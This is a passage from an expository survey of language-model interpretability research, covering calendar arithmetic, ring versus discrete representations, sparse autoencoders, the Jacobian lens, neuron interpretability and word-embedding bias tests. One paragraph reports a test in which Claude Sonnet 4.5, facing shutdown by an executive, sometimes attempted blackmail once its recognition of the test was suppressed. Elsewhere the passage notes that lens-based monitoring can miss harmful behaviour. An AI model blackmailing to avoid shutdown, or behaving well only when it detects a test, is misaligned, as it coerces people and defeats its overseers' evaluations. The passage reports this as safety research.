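If word statistics produce the circle of months, the circle is weak evidence about how a model does calendar sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August and turning halfway around the circle.

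The evidence comes from swapping information between prompts. Feucht and colleagues searched the activations at the last token for small subspaces that hold the two inputs and the result, and found the result at layer 18. When they copied its subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, never the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to March. Swaps of this kind gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, including some in which the model added 100 and answered 114.

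For some questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied information still contained the correct sum, 30. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the number into a month. The circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The addition does involve circles, but they are based on the decimal system. The model represents a sum by its position on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 4 and 14 share a point on the circle with period 10 but lie on opposite sides of the circle with period 20. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 units in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the total. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other units in that layer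 to zero cut it only to 86 percent.

These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the day, in early layers, where the circle identifies the input. The model computes the sum later, at another token. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that require counting forward, so the results may differ for other models or questions.

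Other tasks give mixed results. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B compares numbers largely with linear representations, even though its number vectors also form curves. But *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve representing the number of characters in a line of text to place line breaks.

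### A continuous ring or seven points

If a model represents the days of the week on a continuous circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something, such as late on Monday night. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in layer 30 of Mistral. The activation of "Monday" shifted slightly towards Sunday after the words "very early on" and slightly towards Tuesday after "very late on". But they noted that the days otherwise formed separate clusters with nothing between them.

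Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, make a stronger case for the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured the distances between activations in a straight line. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

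Next, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn along a path from one day to another. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line through the inside of the ring, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs from the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those from the straight path. They also searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs, and the resulting paths bent in much the same way as the activation curve.

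Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, argue that the weekday ring is a set of seven separate states. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation of the day's name around a fitted ring in equal steps. At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, the output changed more smoothly.

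They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. For movements along the ring, points between the days were 3.7 times as sensitive as the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For movements in all directions combined, the difference was only 12 percent in Llama, 30 percent in Mistral and 1 percent in GPT-2 XL.

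Earlier work suggests that low sensitivity marks the kinds of activation a model normally produces, but Gupta and colleagues say this is not certain. Part of the pattern also comes from the day names in the output. When the researchers excluded those tokens, the seven peaks shrank but did not disappear. Seven separate regions are perhaps unsurprising at layer 2, because the text contains only seven day names. Testing whether the gaps between these regions have a meaning is more informative.

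One candidate is the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times. Earlier times shifted the activation towards the previous day and later times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8 percent) of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring.

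To test whether the ring affects the model's behaviour, they steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If positions between days on the ring encoded the time of day, moving halfway to the next day should change the predicted time by about twelve hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours (72 seconds). A push of the same size along the main direction separating early from late times, which lies outside the ring, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

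Points between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to the reverse, using pairs of days one, two and three days apart. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved inwards along one of the two days' spokes rather than around the ring towards the other day. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke. The pattern was less clear for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together to separate cleanly.

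In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended with the name of a day, activations for the same day were spread so widely that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the spread from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring and left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, rather than moving any of them towards its neighbours.

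Both sets of steering results can be right. When Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions from the earlier study, they again found steps when they steered the day's name at layer 2 and a smooth change when they steered the answer at layer 28. Layer 28 is so close to the output that the model converts an activation there almost directly into scores for tokens. A point between two days then gives a mixture of their scores, even if the model never produces such a point itself and the point represents nothing. The curve is still the better path for steering in late layers, but seven points in a circular order fit the evidence about what the model represents better than a continuous ring does. This may not hold for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

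### Separating straight parts from curved parts

An activation usually combines many features, and an analyst may want to know how much of it is curved without first finding every curve. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this using the tangent space, the directions in which an activation can move slightly and stay within the set of activations the model produces.

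Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the strength of an ordinary feature, and the other two are a position on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At the activation (2, 0.6, 0.8), strengthening the feature moves the activation along (1, 0, 0), and going around the circle moves it along (0, −0.8, 0.6). Projecting the activation onto these two directions gives (2, 0, 0). This keeps all of the ordinary feature but removes the position on the circle, because a circle's radius is perpendicular to its tangent. Subtracting the projection from the activation leaves the curved part, (0, 0.6, 0.8).

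Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network that had learned two tasks, adding numbers modulo 53 and reproducing a list of eight numbers. The network used circles for the first task and ordinary directions for the second. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network could still reproduce the list, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. When they kept only the remainder, it could add but did badly on the list.

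In language models, the tangent space is harder to estimate. The researchers took small steps between neighbouring tokens in the embedding table and calculated how each step would change the later activation. They then used the J-lens, a tool that estimates which tokens an activation makes more likely later in the text, to test whether the tangent part or the remainder still revealed the expected content. In Qwen2.5 7B, the tangent part revealed it more clearly than the full activation on five of six sets of tests and about equally well on the sixth. Unlike in Qwen, on arithmetic the remainder did better than the full activation in OLMo-2 7B, and both parts did worse than the full activation in Llama 3.2 3B.

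This suggests that most of the readable content lies along straight directions, with arithmetic as a partial exception. However, the J-lens is a linear method and may miss content that later layers read nonlinearly. The separation is also only approximate, because a circle whose centre is not at the origin is still partly in the tangent part.

### Emotions

Emotions are a useful test case because psychologists have long measured how people arrange them. The two standard scales are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal, so a plot of the two scales often forms a V with neutral emotions at the bottom.

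Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a linear probe could tell them apart, and drew maps from these distances. The maps were V-shaped. They then rotated and rescaled each map to fit human ratings of emotion words. The fit was significantly better than with shuffled labels in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14. They used only comments that the models had classified correctly, less than a fifth of the total, which may make the maps look tidier.

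The curvature was modest. A method that measures distance along the V preserved neighbours better than a straight-line method when the map had one dimension, but the advantage almost disappeared with two or more. Linear methods should therefore work reasonably well for emotions. Choi and Weber also cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found linear representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, again organised by valence and arousal. Steering along them changed how often the model showed behaviours such as blackmail and sycophancy.

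## Breaking a vector into named parts

A probe only finds the concepts its designer chose to look for. To list everything an activation contains, a researcher has to split it into parts without choosing the concepts in advance, and then work out what each part means. The parts can come from a second network that learns them from the activations, from the directions of the tokens in the vocabulary, or from the model's own neurons.

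### More features than dimensions

A model with 4,096 numbers per vector could represent only 4,096 features if their directions all had to be perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Such directions are plentiful in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

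For example, a two-dimensional vector can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the vector is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. When the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and its projection onto each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1.

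Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. In 4,096 dimensions, 20 active features of strength 1 typically change the reading of any other feature by √20/64, or 0.07. With 1,000 active features, the change is about 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from a real signal.

The number of directions that fit also depends on how much overlap the model tolerates. In June 2026, Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated this tolerance from the embedding table, taking the average cosine between tokens plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the result was 0.0645. If no pair of vectors may exceed that cosine, only about 277 random vectors fit. Guha then used an optimisation program to push vectors as far apart as possible, and fitted this formula to the results:

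number of directions ≤ d × exp(d × ε² / 1.293)

Here d is the number of dimensions and ε is the tolerance. A version with more adjustable constants gives a limit of about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

That number is very uncertain. The simpler formula, which fitted Guha's data almost as well (an average error of 7.9 percent, compared with 5.4), gives about 2 billion for the same model. The experiments used at most 32,000 vectors, so both figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The limit also rises steeply with the tolerance. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the limit more than 800,000-fold. Guha recommends using the limits mainly to compare models, and notes that they describe what the geometry allows, not how many features a model has learned. Features may also tolerate more or less overlap than token embeddings do.

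The limit of 277 random vectors applies only if every pair has a cosine below 0.0645, and real tokens don't meet that condition. In the eight embedding tables that *LLaCO* measured, the average token had a neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.23. The gap between 277 and the model's 32,000 tokens therefore doesn't support Guha's inference that training packs vectors unusually tightly.

### Sparse autoencoders

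If activations are sums of a few features from a long list, a program might recover the list from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. It trains on activations from one layer while the language model stays fixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens of web text. Each activation had 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoder had 32 times as many features, or 73,728.

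The first half of the network, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative results to zero:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

Each number in z is the strength of one feature. The second half, the decoder, has a learned direction for every feature. It rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = z₁ × direction₁ + z₂ × direction₂ + … + constant

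Training adjusts both halves to minimise

loss = (length of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of all strengths)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. With the three directions on the flat page, the vector (2, 0) is twice the first direction. Because the three directions add up to zero, it is also three times the first plus one each of the others. Both descriptions are exact, but the strengths sum to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, shorter description.

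The penalty also shrinks the feature strengths. If λ is 0.2, the loss for (2, 0) is lowest at a strength of 1.9 rather than 2, because lowering the strength slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, an activation had between 80 and 320 active features, depending on the settings.

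At this stage the features are only numbered. To name one, researchers collect texts on which it is active and have a language model write a description. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on other texts. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that strengthening a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

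### Are the features the model's own?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them, so explained variance is a poor measure of success. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. The test is probably harder than the real problem, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions (a typical cosine of 0.1) than in Gemma's 2,304 (0.02).

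On real activations nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts had to stay at or near random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

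In one of the partly random versions, directions could move as long as their cosine with their random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could therefore still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which is a very close match in 2,304 dimensions. The near-ties are strong evidence that the tests are too easy, but weaker evidence that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

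Autoencoders and several other methods have also produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, according to work cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares this to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.

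Tests of sparse autoencoders can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. One trains a classifier on biased examples, in which all the doctors might be men, then deletes the autoencoder features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the test deleted 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoder trained, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better. On artificial data with known features, deleting many features gave worse autoencoders higher scores. A high score on this test is therefore little reason to trust an autoencoder for work on social bias. The most reliable test used a few features to detect concepts across 113 datasets, but even that test had trouble telling similar autoencoders apart.

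Autoencoders can also produce different features when researchers repeat the training. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found them highly sensitive to their settings and random starting values. A list of features is therefore one possible description of a layer, and a researcher who relies on a particular feature needs to test it on new text and by intervention. Researchers still commonly use autoencoders in this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new variant.

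### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Every model already has a set of named directions in its unembedding, one for each token in the vocabulary. Normally the model uses them only after the last layer. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied them to activations from the middle layers, as if the model stopped there, and read the highest-scoring tokens. This work became known as the logit lens, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) credits it with the idea of reading the residual stream as a series of guesses at the next token.

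The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as it does in the last layer. This assumption holds in the last few layers but fails in earlier ones. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a trained correction to each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Because it is trained to do this, it tends to show the final answer and miss the steps that lead to it.

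The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures the correction by looking at what the later layers do. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If one nudges a middle-layer activation slightly, the final activations at that token and at later tokens change too. A table called the Jacobian lists how much each of their numbers changes per unit of nudge. The researchers averaged this table over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gave one matrix J for each layer, and used it like this:

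token scores = softmax(unembedding × norm(J × activation))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Setting J to leave the activation unchanged gives the logit lens.

Suppose that a model has two numbers per vector and that the unembedding direction for "spider" is (0, 1). A middle-layer activation of (1, 0) has a dot product of 0 with this direction, so the logit lens doesn't detect "spider". But suppose the later layers add, on average, 3 to the second number for every 1 in the first. Ignoring rescaling, J then turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), and the dot product becomes 3. The same calculation gives "spider" a middle-layer direction of (3, 1), called its J-lens vector. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, a small push in this direction raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts.

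Averaging over contexts preserves effects that are similar in most of them and tends to cancel effects that vary between them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow coherently through the layers. The lens may therefore miss a concept that affects the output differently each time.

### What Claude can report and reason with

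The Anthropic researchers wanted to know which internal concepts a model can put into words and use in reasoning. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its vocabulary has many more J-lens vectors than an activation has dimensions. Almost any activation could be written as a sum of enough of these vectors, so they considered only sums of a few, usually up to 25, with positive coefficients. They call the set of these sums the J-space.

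One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word in 54 percent of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

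The vector for "spider" might have worked because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the unspoken concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept worked at earlier layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

The lens can also show a calculation unrelated to the text the model is writing. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared much less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

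In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and replacing its vector with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". The researchers acknowledge that this result is less surprising, because J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make a token more likely.

They therefore repeated the experiments with concept vectors computed from average activations, without the lens. They split each vector into the part that J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder, and exchanged each part separately:

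| What the researchers exchanged | Named item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the first experiment and 10 to 15 percent in the second, but it produced most of the effect. When the researchers prevented later layers from rebuilding the concept in J-space, the remainder's success rates fell to 0 and 6 percent. The comparison still favors the J-space part somewhat, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the output.

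The tasks that did not depend on J-space are better evidence that it has a special role. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The model must therefore also represent the language in another form, which it uses for writing.

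Line lengths gave a similar result. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that models can keep track of the number of characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to break lines in the right place, no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke lines.

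The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment barely changed. Performance on math word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

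Anthropic has also used the lens to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, so one reason it had behaved well was that it recognised the test. In most of the other trials, it refused on ethical grounds.

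### The limits of the lens

The J-lens leaves most of an activation unexplained. The researchers estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical token in the middle layers, and that these account for at most 10 percent of the variance.

The lens also represents concepts only as single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and one that matches no single token may not appear at all. This may explain some failed interventions. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 attempts gave the expected answer, and most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap. Even a correct list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how they relate, so the same list could fit many different thoughts.

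Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, including almost all of those from roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether these early layers lack understandable concepts or hold them in a form the lens can't read. They also can't predict which tasks will involve J-space. They warn that monitoring with the lens alone isn't enough, because a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using J-space, as it does when handling line breaks.

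The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available to many parts of the brain. The researchers compare what the model and the brain do, and take no position on whether a model has experiences. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities between J-space and the human workspace. The practical results don't depend on this comparison, and Ostrow explains the lens's preferences without it.

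### The case for single neurons

A neuron in a language model is one of the numbers between the two matrices of an MLP layer. The second matrix has one column for each neuron, and the neuron's activation determines how much of that column the layer adds to the residual stream. The MLP's output is therefore already a sum of fixed vectors, and finding them doesn't require training another network.

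Researchers largely gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model from 2023, a human rater could not form any hypothesis about what the median neuron did. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons has to spread each feature over several neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, also from 2023, found that many features shared neurons in early layers, but some features in middle layers appeared to have dedicated neurons.

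In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find the examples that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. The essay's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. Changing the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost zero to 99–100 percent.

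Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

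The essay also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata notes that the exact share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. But *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread.

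In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs its weak activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP sections. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those sections to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Automatic descriptions of neurons also made it possible to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They concede, however, that some neurons are polysemantic.

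*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on 23 models with the same 2.9 percent limit. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but a complete explanation of one prediction in the largest model would need hundreds of thousands of descriptions. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that the results depend on the text used. Safety researchers care most about unexpected situations, which ordinary text may not contain.

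*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, makes a narrower case for neurons, based on what they add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It uses the J-lens to interpret each neuron's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

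Two other findings also answer objections to studying neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

### What remains of superposition

A defender of superposition can accept most of these findings. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates two ideas that people often conflate. Polysemanticity is an observation about which inputs activate a neuron, whereas superposition is a claim about how a space holds more features than it has dimensions. A model whose neurons each respond to a single feature can therefore still use superposition in its residual stream.

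Interpretable neurons may even require superposition. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, and they all write to the same vector of 5,376 numbers. If even a tenth of them each added a distinct concept, there would be more concepts than dimensions, and the concepts' directions would have to overlap. This isn't conclusive, because many neurons may add the same concept or combine to add one. But the case for neurons doesn't rule out superposition unless their outputs are shown to have few distinct meanings.

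The 1 percent finding also doesn't rule out polysemanticity. It covers only two unrelated concepts at the same moment, so it could miss a neuron that plays one role in legal texts and another in recipes. And because the J-lens describes outputs only in single tokens, it may miss a second concept that no single token names.

Cammarata's argument does more damage to the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts arbitrarily. The best-known example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. Cammarata, who found it with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published example. Defenders of the idea can reply that this concerns an image model, and point to the millions of features that autoencoders found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder evidence is weaker than it once was, since autoencoders also find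 plausible features in networks with random weights.

Neurons can be useful even if the dispute stays unresolved. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open-weight models and used them without further training. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

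## Measuring social bias from vectors

Researchers can look for social bias with probes or concept directions, but the best-known measure needs only cosine similarities. It is based on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. In the test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are grouped with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate the ideas, and have used the same design for race, gender and age.

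*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which applies the design of the Implicit Association Test to word vectors and replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. The researcher fixes the word lists in advance. Unlike the analogies about doctors and nurses, the test has no rule that excludes the unbiased answer.

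### How the test works

The test uses four lists of words. Two are the target groups X and Y, such as male and female names, and two are the attribute sets A and B, such as words for careers and for family. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

Suppose two male names score 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names score −0.02 and −0.06. The group averages are 0.08 and −0.04, which differ by 0.12. The effect size expresses this difference in standard deviations:

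d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

The four scores have a sample standard deviation of 0.073, so d is about 1.64. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in an earlier version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that d can't exceed 2, so 1.64 looks impressive.

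A permutation test checks whether chance could produce the same difference. There are six ways to divide the four names into a first and a second pair, and only the real division gives a difference of 0.12 or more. The one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is far from significant. (The published formula counts only differences larger than the observed one, but the description in words includes equal ones, as is usual.) With eight names in each group there are 12,870 divisions, so the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

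The effect size doesn't depend on how large the cosines are. Scores of 0.010, 0.006, −0.002 and −0.006 also give 1.64, although the differences are a tenth as big. The effect size also stays the same if every original score rises by 0.10, to 0.20, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04. The female names are then also closer to the career words than to the family words, but by less than the male names are. A large effect therefore shows a difference between two groups, but not which attribute either group is closer to. The test may also have a more basic problem. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias.

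### Human-like associations in GloVe

Caliskan and colleagues tested published GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, and found the same direction of association in every case they tried. These are six of the results:

| Target groups | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
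|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because the "subjects" in the GloVe test are words instead of people. So the result of 1.81 for careers doesn't mean that GloVe is more biased than the people in the original study. The result for race leaves out the African American names that hardly occurred in the web text, along with an equal number of randomly chosen European American names.

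They also measured how much closer the vectors for 50 occupations were to female words than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to US labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

These correlations are strong evidence that the cosines contain information about society. They also make the scores harder to judge, since a female association for "nurse" may reflect a stereotype, the fact that most nurses are women, or both. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that only harmful consequences distinguish prejudice from other learned regularities. If so, no calculation on the vectors alone can identify prejudice.

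### From words to sentences

Because activations depend on context, testing newer models requires whole sentences. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into simple sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." and applies the WEAT formulas to one vector per sentence. That vector was the activation of a special token at the start of the text for BERT, the activation of the last token for GPT, and an average over all tokens for ELMo.

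They compared seven systems. The effect sizes for four of them were as follows:

| Test | Average of GloVe vectors | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, single words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers and insects, sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Names and race, single words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Names and race, sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

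The newer models appear to have less racial bias, but with single words, the test also fails to detect that they associate flowers with pleasantness more than they do insects, a common association in text. The test could therefore miss racial bias too. May and colleagues warn that both WEAT and SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model is free of it.

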